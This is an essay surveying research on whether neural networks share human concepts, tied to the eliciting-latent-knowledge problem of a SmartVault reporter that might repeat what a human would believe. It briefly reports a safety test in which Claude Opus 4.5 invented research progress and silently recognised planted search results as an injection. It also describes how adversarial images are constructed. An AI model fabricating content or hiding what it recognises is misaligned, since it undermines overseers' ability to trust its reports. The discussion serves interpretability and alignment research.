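Eliezer Yudkowsky probably made the best-known claim that AI systems will have alien ontologies. In item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, he wrote that an AI doesn't have thoughts built from the concepts we use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, very likely wouldn't translate into comprehensible human thinking even if we could see past the numbers that make up the model.

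In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) tries to trace most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to one "delta", a small difference between their models of the world that produces large differences elsewhere. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. When Wentworth imagines rejecting it himself, he finds a 99% chance of doom reasonable. In that case, nobody could get an AI to follow instructions robustly, because the AI would have no faithful version of what the words mean. Interpretability research could find at best weak correlations that wouldn't generalise well.

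His story makes the extreme assumption that human concepts can't be translated into the AI's at all, which he then calls an oversimplification. In such a world, he would actually expect a translation to exist but to be very long in the AI's internal language, which is almost exactly the mismatch ARC worries about. In the world he considers more likely, most human concepts have a faithful translation that isn't especially long.

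Wentworth puts about a 10–20% probability on Yudkowsky being basically right. That is a reason to fund research that relies on natural abstractions, but it is a problem for a builder following ARC's rules, because even Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, doesn't think he can rule out its failure.

Yudkowsky's reply was milder than item 33. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, and he expected some noticeable agreement with human concepts where those concepts only serve to predict the natural world. He expected less agreement about actions and what one can do with things, and much less about what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the thinker. In his example, an AI that has no such thing as effort might lack the concept "easy to understand" and instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work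 on them. He considers human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

He added that he and Wentworth probably disagreed more about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at a goal, even when a short translation of the goal exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either.

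A reader noticed that the reply differed greatly from the 2022 list, though neither may state Yudkowsky's beliefs perfectly. The difference matters a lot for eliciting knowledge, because if only reflective concepts are alien, a reporter could still describe the vault and the owner could decide for himself whether he liked what he heard.

"The diamond is in the room" looks like one of the safest cases on Yudkowsky's scale. One reply in the discussion listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that aren't reflective, and "diamond" is surely no more reflective than "apple". Another reader objected to "marriage", since a priest and a registrar may disagree about whether a couple were married. "Stolen" has the same problem, because it depends on who owns the diamond and who gave permission. The owner can avoid some of this problem by asking where the diamond is instead of whether anyone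 has stolen it.

The SmartVault's predictor forecasts the results of actions, so it may group objects in the room by what the actuators can do with them, and Yudkowsky expects learners to agree less on such concepts. A predictor might track "things the left arm can lift" where we would track a diamond. It would still have to get the diamond's movements right whenever they affect the footage.

Several readers doubted that human values would be missing either. One argued that people behave enough like agents with goals that a system predicting them efficiently would include their values as fairly explicit variables. The system would even benefit from a concept of the values people try and fail to describe, just as knowing the right answer helps you predict students' mistakes. He didn't think this would make the system share those values, but it might let researchers read them out.

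Another reader argued that an AI with a completely untranslatable ontology would be nearly harmless, because it couldn't understand our textbooks and would have to rediscover science through slow experiments. This is a fair answer to a literal reading of item 33, but it does little to address ARC's counterexample, in which the predictor can work out what people mean.

### Sharks, dolphins and toasters

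*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker claim that its author thinks is more likely to be true. Learners may end up with the same concepts because they face similar data and similar pressures, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both had to swim fast without wasting energy. Alignment researcher Jan Kulveit had used the same animals in an earlier post about AI. The strongest pressure on learners is to compress. An atom-by-atom description of an apple would need about 10^25 numbers, but for many purposes it is enough to describe the apple as an object with a position and a momentum.

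The outcome of evolution also depends on its starting point. Squid hunt in the same sea as sharks, but they have no backbone and a very different shape. Likewise, every network examined so far could share a concept because of something else they have in common, such as their design or training data. The concept might then disappear when developers change that feature. The natural abstraction hypothesis instead attributes shared concepts mostly to the structure of the world.

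The post's main example comes from image classifiers, networks that label pictures. An ordinary classifier gives photographs of apples the same labels as people do. But someone searching for a misleading image can add what looks to us like faint noise to a picture of an apple, and the network will label it a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the labels to match. Fooling these networks took changes that people could recognise, such as turning a cloud into a mountain by giving it a dark outline and using its white parts as snow. Both kinds of network appeared to share our concepts until somebody searched for differences, but only the networks trained with this constraint had learned from photographs a concept of a mountain much like ours.

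The author also predicts that any aliens in our universe should discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. Those of roughly our size should also have categories like solids, liquids, containers and tools. If they studied human data, they should learn the concepts of apples, money and promises too. A diamond in a room is a solid object in a container, so on this view learners that differ fairly widely should still share that concept. They should be less likely to share the concept of theft, which depends on human customs.

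*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes agreement between learners almost entirely to similarities in the learners themselves. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is some evidence against this, since it restricts what any adequate model must contain without assuming anything about how the model works. But the theorem is about what information a model must contain, and the disagreement is mainly about which concepts a learner will use.

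Some readers couldn't see how the convergent abstraction hypothesis differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis. A reply to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that wings evolved repeatedly because physical laws limit the ways of flying, so the repeated evolution and the laws are part of the same phenomenon. The laws do explain why wings kept evolving, but they can still allow other solutions. Someone who had seen only birds and bats might have concluded that everything in the air needs wings, yet a hot-air balloon stays up without them under the same physics.

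Readers also argued about whether similarity depends on the learner. One pointed out that colours that form a tight cluster when described by red, green and blue values may be scattered when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If concepts are clusters, natural concepts require a naturally correct set of dimensions. Another answered that research on natural abstractions uses information theory, which doesn't depend on the choice of dimensions. He drew points from two overlapping sources and warped the picture until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the points still included two sources, and one could still guess fairly well which source each point came from. His example shows that a concept can survive a change of dimensions, but he admitted that the human eye couldn't recover this one, and a reporter might have similar trouble.

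The most useful objection concerned the pressures that lead learners to a concept. A critic of the post thought that two are more or less universal, the pressures to predict well and to save time and memory. If those two are enough to produce a concept, a more capable predictor should have it too, whatever its design. He said the hypothesis would lose the strength he cared about if learners had to share more than that. He also guessed that our concept of "good" isn't natural in this sense. The post's author didn't claim to know the answer in reply, and had already written of the natural and the merely convergent possibilities, "I don't know which world we're in".

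## Do networks trained on human data use human concepts?

Even if the world doesn't force our concepts on every learner, training data might. The argument that networks trained on human text and photographs will have human concepts goes like this:

1. People's concepts shape what they write and photograph, so a network that predicts this material well has to model much of what people model.
2. Gradient descent favours simple structures that serve many predictions at once.
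3. Everyday human concepts are structures of this kind.
4. Therefore, networks trained on human data will contain human concepts in a form that is easy to find.

The first premise is strongest for text. To predict the end of a detective story well, a model has to track who has the diamond. It also has to track what the butler believes about the diamond, because the butler will talk about it. A network trained on human text therefore learns the concepts that a direct translator needs and those that a human simulator needs. If the argument succeeds, both reporters become easier to train, and it isn't obvious which benefits more.

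The conclusion also leaves open whether a network uses the concepts it represents to make its predictions. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor learned partly from captioned films and has a variable for "the diamond is in the room" that it uses to write captions. It might forecast footage without using that variable. If a strange plan makes the variable wrong while the forecast stays right, a reporter that reads the variable will give the wrong answer.

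### Counting shared neighbours

The best-known evidence that networks are becoming more alike comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). They propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality, which they liken to Plato's ideal reality. They expect this because they argue that networks favour simple fits to the data, that few representations suit many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation.

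A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a vector. Two pictures are neighbours, for a given network, if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. For each picture *i*, let *N_A*(*i*) and *N_B*(*i*) be the sets of *k* pictures that networks *A* and *B* place nearest to it. Huh and colleagues measured how much these sets overlap:

score = average over *i* of |*N_A*(*i*) ∩ *N_B*(*i*)| / *k*

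The score is 1 if the networks always pick the same neighbours and 0 if they never share one. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers took captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. But the highest agreement score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, meaning that about 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

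In one of their smaller studies, they reproduced an earlier finding that models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them. They then recovered roughly the same arrangement by counting how often colours appear together in photographs.

They also offer a mathematical reason why text and pictures might lead to the same place. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. In the ideal case, the similarity such a network gives to *a* and *b* is, up to a constant:

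log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

Suppose snow and sledges each appear in 1 scene in 500, and appear together in 1 scene in 1,000. They appear together 250 times as often as they would if they were unrelated. If every scene has its own photograph and caption, counting photographs gives the same ratio as counting captions.

The proof requires that different events never produce the same observation, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this often fails for real observations. Camera tampering is meant to make a theft produce the same footage as a night without one, so the proof gives no reason to expect that a network trained on the SmartVault's footage will distinguish the two.

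### How much of the agreement comes from the measure?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks can look more alike than they are. First, some popular measures that compare the overall geometry of two sets of vectors give even unrelated networks a positive score when the vectors have many dimensions and the sample of inputs is small. This inflates the scores of wider networks, because their vectors have more dimensions. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks are therefore more likely to get a high score by chance, since two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

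To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and recalculated the score each time. They set a threshold, *t*, that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. An observed score *s* then becomes (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), or zero if it falls below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

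They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used geometric measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the neighbour score. They conclude that networks' representations are increasingly similar in which things are close together, but not in how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so this contrast could have more than one explanation.

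The neighbour score can make two networks look more alike than they are when the collection of pictures is small, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes. The original study used only 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, two networks may both match a picture of a car with the only other car because nothing closer is available. Among millions of pictures, a vision model might choose a car in the same pose, while a language model might choose a caption that mentions the same make.

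When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two models now shared, on average, less than 0.1 of their ten nearest neighbours, though this was still far above chance. Size alone can't explain the drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of pictures instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language held steady. The networks apparently share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

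Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the stronger new models agreed with vision models less than the old trend predicted. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

Longer captions, which leave out less of the picture, narrowed the remaining gap between vision and language models at first, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words, well short of the agreement between two vision models. The gap was smaller when the comparison was limited to which pictures within a single category were most alike. Vision and language models then reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, compared with 51–58% for the whole collection. So the two kinds of network share a good deal of detail, at least within familiar categories.

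Although some researchers have become more doubtful, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming. It finds no consensus, however, about what networks are converging to.

High and low similarity scores are both weaker evidence about eliciting knowledge than they look. Suppose two networks record the same hundred facts about every picture, but the second gives the lighting a hundred times more weight. A picture's nearest neighbours would be very different in the two networks, yet a short rule could read "there is a diamond" from either. If two networks instead agree on 99 facts and only one records whether the diamond is genuine, they would share nearly all their neighbours, but the owner couldn't find out from the other network whether his diamond is genuine.

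A more direct test is how easily one network can use another's vectors. Huh and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear map, which only takes weighted sums. The combined system answered questions about pictures and captioned them quite well, so a translation from vision to words can be very simple. But the map was learned from examples, and the owner of the SmartVault has no correct examples of the tampering he can't detect.

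### Monkeys and benchmarks

Agreement among networks would not be very reassuring if they were all becoming less like humans. One way to check is to show pictures to monkeys and record from the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps to recognise objects. Researchers then try to predict the recordings from the activity of a network that has seen the same pictures.

For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted the recordings from the monkeys' neurons. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that this trend has reversed, with predictions getting worse as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes much the same point in its title.

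The monkey result fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, the hypothesis implies that if brains share the representation that networks are approaching, larger models, and those trained on more tasks or more kinds of data, should match brain recordings better. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the monkey result concerns skill at one task, whereas the hypothesis is about networks that do many things well. Consistent with this reply, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, agreed less with language models after extra training on ImageNet.

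The reply may save the hypothesis but makes it less useful to the SmartVault's owner, who trains his predictor hard on one task, forecasting what a camera will show. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems might find shortcuts, or even effective representations "detached from reality".

The monkey result is only modest evidence of alien concepts, however. A network might stop resembling the neurons in a monkey's brain and still have an ordinary concept of a banana. The recordings show how a brain encodes pictures, and two systems can encode the same concept in different ways.

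### Small changes that break agreement

Adversarial examples show more directly that a network's concept can differ from ours even when its answers on unaltered inputs match ours. These are slightly altered inputs, like the apple that a classifier labels a toaster. To make one, an attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the network's score for the wrong label, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. A common test limits the change in each colour value to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%.

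The classifier may have agreed with people about every ordinary apple in its test set, but its category boundary runs very close to those apples in places where ours doesn't. The search over plans in the SmartVault is more limited than an attacker who edits pixels, because it can only act through the actuators. But a reporter reads many numbers from inside the predictor, and each plan changes them differently. If the reporter's concept of a diamond has a boundary like the classifier's, the search may well find a plan that crosses it.

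Training a network on copies of each picture at several resolutions might bring its concepts closer to ours, because a pattern that misleads it at full sharpness may disappear in a blurred copy. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) used this method and also robustly combined guesses from the network's intermediate layers, which an attack on the final answer often fails to fool. It reported 72% accuracy under attack on small images in ten categories and 48% on a similar set with a hundred categories, without training on any attacked images.

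These figures shouldn't be treated as established. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examines the method and describes how it adds random noise to each copy and randomly shifts its position and colour. Randomness can hide which pixel changes would fool the network without removing the weakness, so an attacker who accounts for it may still succeed. The cloud that attackers could only turn into a recognisable mountain is therefore promising evidence, but not proof, that design can restore agreement. Even on the original figures, the network mislabelled more than half of the attacked pictures in the harder set.

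### Reading words inside a language model

Vision models get their human concepts mostly from labels and from what people choose to photograph. The argument that training on human data produces human concepts should be stronger for language models, and researchers can now test it by changing a concept inside a model and observing the effect.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a large study of this kind in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the internal patterns that dispose a model to output particular words. Let *h* be the vector of activations at some layer. The researchers calculate how a small change in *h* affects the model's final layer, at the current word and at later ones, and average this effect over a thousand texts to get a matrix *J*. They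 then apply the model's own final step, a matrix *W* that turns the last layer into a score for every word:

word scores = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*)

Here norm is a standard rescaling. The highest-scoring words are those that *h* would, on average, make the model more likely to output, even if none appears in its answer.

In one test, Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in the smallest model tested and 70% in two larger ones.

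The study also gives some direct support to the premise about reusable structure. Replacing "France" with "China" could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so different parts of the network were using the same pattern. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which the model may represent in a form the lens doesn't capture.

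The lens has recovered something that a model left out of its answer. During a safety test, an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and described invented research progress instead. While it processed the results, the top words in the lens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so it had apparently classified them as a trick without saying so. This is eliciting latent knowledge on a small scale, although the auditor already knew the right answer because it had fabricated the results.

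### How much is left unexplained?

Typically, only about 25 of these word patterns are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of a model's activity that such small combinations can describe. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, a measure of how much they differ between inputs.

Variance measures how large a pattern is, not how much it matters, so explaining 10% of the variance does not mean that people can explain only 10% of the model and that the other 90% is alien. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for another item's put the new item among the model's five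 most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

People also have words for many of the features outside the J-space. When the researchers used a different method to break activity into separate features, those outside the J-space were mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping. The study doesn't measure how much of the model's computation people can explain. Such a measure would be hard to define, because a feature can have a clear name even when the calculation that uses it is obscure.

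The lens has more serious limits. It looks for patterns tied to single words or fragments of words, so it will probably miss a concept that has no name, or show it as a scatter of loosely related words. It also shows which concepts are active but not how they fit together. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers sometimes can't make sense of it even in later layers.

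A fair objection is that a tool built from the model's vocabulary was always going to find human concepts. The swaps partly answer this by showing that the familiar concepts affect the model's conclusions, but they can't rule out unfamiliar ones. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though *J-Space*, an explainer by an outside author, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

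### When the report and the prediction come apart

The most troubling result for eliciting knowledge concerns a concept that was plainly human and plainly present. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". What happened next depended on the task:

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
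| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give that language's word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after a French sentence is inserted | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but the model used that pattern only to answer questions about the language. It relied on some other representation of the same fact to continue the passage. Results were similar across eight passages.

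Language models are first trained to continue text, so this task corresponds to forecasting footage in the SmartVault. After the swap, the model correctly predicted Spanish text but identified it as French. A reporter that read the obvious pattern would have made the same mistake. Even a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can therefore have a concept without using it to predict.

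In a second experiment, the model read text broken into lines of similar width and then continued it, starting each new line at about the right place. To do this, it must have kept some track of line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten most active patterns at each word, apart from those for words the model was about to output. With the strongest suppression, the model still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does. The researchers can't yet tell in advance which tasks will depend on it.

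None of this shows that the representations outside the J-space are alien. The one that kept the text in Spanish might be a second, equally simple copy of the concept "Spanish" that the lens doesn't detect. The two representations also agreed until someone intervened on one of them. But ARC worries about plans that might make them disagree without any intervention. In this case, a well-informed builder could have found a human concept, confirmed that it affected the model's answers, and still been reading the wrong copy.

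### What this means for today's models

A critic of the alien-ontology assumption can reasonably conclude that current language models contain many everyday concepts, that a simple pattern is often enough to identify one, and that models use these patterns in multi-step reasoning. This would be surprising if human concepts had no short translation into a network's terms. The critic can add that developers increasingly build other systems on top of language models. Huh and colleagues note that many vision models already start from one, so the SmartVault's predictor might well inherit concepts from human text before it is trained on any vault data.

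A defender of the worst-case assumption can accept this evidence and still doubt that it covers the cases that matter. The experiments concern spiders, countries and languages, where the researchers knew the right answer and had a word for it. ARC's examples concern facts that nobody labelled, and a network could represent spiders much as humans do but represent transistors very differently.

Networks may also resemble one another partly because of choices their developers make. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They add that developers may also favor similar designs because the available chips suit them. More varied data wouldn't necessarily remove the human influence, since people also designed the satellites and medical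 scanners that would supply it. This is reassuring while developers keep training on such data, but it is less relevant to a system that learns mainly from its own trial and error.

The two sides could learn more from repeating the Spanish experiment on a network that forecasts video. Researchers would find the pattern that represents an object's position, change it, and see whether the object moved in the forecast. If it did, the network would be using a concept people can read to make its forecast. If the network's description of the scene changed but the forecast didn't, a reporter trained on that pattern would be reading something the predictor doesn't rely on.

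## Does superhuman ability move a model's concepts away from ours?

Human concepts help a model match human performance because people produced its training data, but a model may need different concepts to forecast better than people do. If so, the human concepts researchers have found in today's language models are temporary.

### How training might leave our concepts behind

One argument is that once a model has made full use of the distinctions people draw, it can only become more accurate by finding others. A concept groups things together and ignores the differences between them. People ignore many differences because they can't see them or have no use for them, but a model that predicts video footage in fine detail may benefit from them. For example, two diamonds that look identical to the SmartVault's owner may scatter light slightly differently. Training rewards the model for using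 any such difference that improves its predictions.

But people may be far from making full use of their own concepts, so a model could surpass them without new ones. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability, namely more computing power, a new way of reasoning about existing knowledge, and knowledge people don't have. Only the last clearly requires new concepts. A chess program can beat a champion by looking much further ahead, without having a better idea of what makes a position good.

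Another argument is that reinforcement learning could move a model's concepts away from ours. A language model is first trained to predict what people wrote, which favors concepts close to ours. If developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it only for correct answers, it gets the same reward however it reaches them, so there is less pressure to keep its concepts close to ours. This would allow the concepts to drift but wouldn't force them to. The model also starts with many human concepts, and adapting these may be easier for gradient descent than replacing them.

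Christiano and colleagues worry about efficiency instead. Their breaker objects to using AI assistants as teachers because "gradient descent is more efficient than science". By science they mean every process in which people improve their understanding through changes they can follow, such as considering an argument or running an experiment. The changes that gradient descent makes to a network needn't correspond to any step a scientist would take. Either process might be the more efficient way to acquire a particular piece of knowledge.

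Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into. They find it very plausible that a more powerful successor would cost much less to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people know only that these networks predict well.

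As an invented example, suppose training the successor takes 10^24 operations and training the explainer takes 10^26. A developer who will accept a 10% increase in compute can use 10^23 operations for explanations. This is a thousandth of what the explainer needs, so the builder would fail.

The protein example relies on intuition, not measurement, about how much time and computing power people would need. It doesn't require concepts beyond human understanding, because people might be able to grasp any one of the network's concepts but lack the resources to learn them all. A biologist can use AlphaFold without understanding it because it outputs the protein shape she wants to know, which she can check in a laboratory. The SmartVault's owner is in a worse position because the predictor outputs footage, which may not show what he wants to know.

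In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention the hope that people might need gradient descent only for narrow subjects, such as the behaviour of transistors, and could keep their own understanding of everything else, which would limit the problem. It isn't clear how such narrow models would fit together, or how narrow they must be to be safe. Christiano and colleagues set the hope aside because they want to prepare for systems that quickly build broad, useful and incomprehensible models of the world.

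### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, has a conjecture about when networks are easiest to understand. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah replied that the description was pretty accurate. The curve falls, rises and falls again:

| Model's ability | Its concepts | How well people can understand it |
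|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as a straight-line fit | A few numbers with plain meanings | Very well |
| Stronger, but well below people | Confused, because the model lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs | Badly |
| Approaching human level | Crisp and familiar | Better and better |
| Beyond human level | Crisp but increasingly alien | Worse and worse |

Olah's evidence for the rise was that better networks tended to have clearer concepts. For instance, he found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Anthropic's later experiments on its Claude models also fit the rise, since swapping one concept for another produced the expected answer more often in the two larger models than in the smallest. None of this is evidence about the fall, which Olah offered as a hypothesis.

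Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, doubted even the evidence for the rise. Image classifiers appear to use concepts close to ours, but he thought it was hard to reason confidently about these concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. Researchers often study a neuron by searching for the image that activates it most, and a wide enough search finds bizarre images that don't look like anything. Filan also pointed out that familiar concepts can still be hard to find inside a system. People easily understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists can't easily recover them from a brain's wiring and chemistry.

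A reader asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go and surpassed the best human players, would fall on the curve. Olah said he could only offer "wild speculation", but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. He added that even ordinary vision models have abstractions that people lack, and that these models had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort, and he expected the curve's downward slope to consist of concepts that are extremely useful once learned but take more and more work to learn.

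Olah's alien concepts are therefore milder than the ones ARC worries about most. His are still crisp, so a researcher could presumably isolate one and study what it does, whereas ARC fears tangled variables that people might not recognise as concepts at all. If Olah is right, a reporter would have to handle a growing number of unfamiliar concepts, each with a definite meaning.

Hubinger thought the fall at the end of the curve came only from assuming that an unaided person does the interpreting. If AI systems helped the overseer, interpretability might keep rising or at least level off. ARC's protein example is meant to counter this hope. Even if AI assistants could make every alien concept understandable in principle, the explanations could still require far more resources than the model they explain.

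### Would powerful AIs agree with one another?

If capable systems do move away from our concepts, they might still all move in the same direction. In a forum discussion of the natural abstraction hypothesis, one commenter expected that almost no powerful AI would have an ontology like ours, because they thought very powerful AIs would arrive at similar ways of modelling the world, all different from ours.

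On this view, networks would first grow more like us as they improved, then less like us while still resembling one another. This would fit the findings that better vision models are more alike and that better image classifiers have become worse at predicting the activity of monkeys' neurons.

The commenter gave no evidence that the shared ontology would be alien. If it were, translating the first system's concepts would be just as hard, but a builder could reuse much of that translation for the next system.

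As an extreme case of an alien ontology, other participants imagined a model that predicts everything using quantum field theory, which describes matter as excitations in fields that fill space. One participant asked why such a model would use human concepts when its own simulation would predict better. Another didn't see why this mattered, since the model could work out what people mean by "company" by predicting how a person would answer questions about examples.

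A third participant replied that this works only while there is a person to predict. Suppose developers reward the model whenever its output matches a philosopher's judgments. It might learn to predict his opinions, but it might instead learn to predict sound waves in one part of his room, or the contents of the computer memory that stores his writings. These all match during training, but they stop matching once he leaves the room or somebody reconfigures the memory. The model may then continue to use a quantity that no longer means anything to people. Testing the model on data held back from training may not reveal this, because that data contains the same coincidences.

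A machine-learning engineer in the discussion had several objections:

- Quantum fields would help the model predict text only if it could also read the next word out of its simulation, so training would give it constant practice at translating.
- Training on so much English should produce a solid link between the model's variables and English words. A preference for simple solutions should also pull the variables themselves towards those of an English speaker.
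- The example is really about a model that knows almost everything about the physical world, which is a separate matter from whether its concepts are alien.
- If the model did worse on data from after training, the failures would be fairly obvious, and the company that built it would have a financial reason to fix them.

The other side agreed that nobody could actually run the quantum simulation and said that it was meant as a worst case.

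The engineer's point about practice is a good reason to expect that a model trained on text can produce the words a person would use. But a model that predicts the philosopher's next sentence by simulating him has computed what he would say about the diamond, which is the human simulator's answer. The model gets much less practice at stating where the diamond is when the philosopher is wrong. Some documents, such as a police report written after someone notices a theft, correct earlier mistakes, but no document corrects a mistake that nobody ever discovers. Undiscovered mistakes also wouldn't produce the obvious failures the engineer was counting on.

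### New concepts alongside old ones

A model that needs new concepts doesn't have to give up its old ones. Newton's theory of gravity gets Mercury's orbit wrong by about 43 seconds of arc per century, and Einstein's theory accounts for the difference. Astronomers who adopted Einstein's theory changed their minds about what gravity is but still talk about Mercury, the Sun and the orbit. Engineers still use Newton's laws to build bridges because they are accurate enough and much easier to calculate with.

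Scientists do discard some concepts. Chemists once explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that modern chemistry says doesn't exist. But phlogiston was part of a theory about why things burn, and the concepts of flame and ash outlasted that theory. The diamond's location is more like ash than phlogiston, so the history of science gives some reason to expect that a better predictor would keep track of it.

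A network may be more likely to keep an old concept if it uses that concept often. Suppose a predictor has learned a description of the room detailed enough to work out the diamond's location. A separate variable for the location adds no information, but it can save computation. If working out the location takes 10,000 operations and 1,000 later steps need it, recomputing it each time takes 10 million operations. Storing it takes 10,000 operations, plus 1,000 to look it up. If only one step needs the location, storing it saves nothing.

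This favours everyday objects, because much of what happens in a room depends on where they are. The case is weaker for facts that rarely affect the footage. Storing whether the diamond is genuine may do little to improve a predictor's accuracy if a perfect fake would look and move the same way.

Having to predict what people in the footage will do is another reason for a model to keep human concepts, since what a thief does depends on where he believes the diamond is. Talking to people also requires some grasp of their concepts. But a model may use one representation to talk and another to predict, as Claude did when it called a Spanish passage French but continued it in fluent Spanish.

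### Human concepts in a network that never saw human games

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a good test of these arguments because it learned chess without any human games. It played against itself, and training adjusted its network to predict which moves its search would choose and who would win. The trained program plays far better than any person. If models get human concepts only from human data, AlphaZero shouldn't have any.

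*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network. The researchers took many concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program with human-written rules for scoring features such as king safety and piece mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has two bishops on squares of different colours. They then ran positions from a large archive of human games through the network and recorded its internal activations.

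For each concept, they trained a probe, a small model that tries to read the concept out of the activations. The probe takes the 16,384 activations *z* at one layer and computes a weighted sum:

*estimate* = *w* · *z* + *b*

A penalty keeps most of the weights in *w* at or near zero, so the probe has to find a fairly compact pattern. For concepts with numerical scores, McGrath and colleagues measured the probe's success on new positions by:

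*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (total squared variation in the concept)

A probe's *r*² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always guesses the average. At an *r*² of 0.75, its typical error is half the concept's ordinary variation.

A probe might succeed just because the board already contains the answer, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes directly on the network's input. As another control, they trained probes to predict random numbers. Probes recovered many concepts more accurately from inside the network than from its input, so the network had partly computed those concepts. The recovery was usually incomplete. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run, which suggests that they didn't appear just because of the random starting weights.

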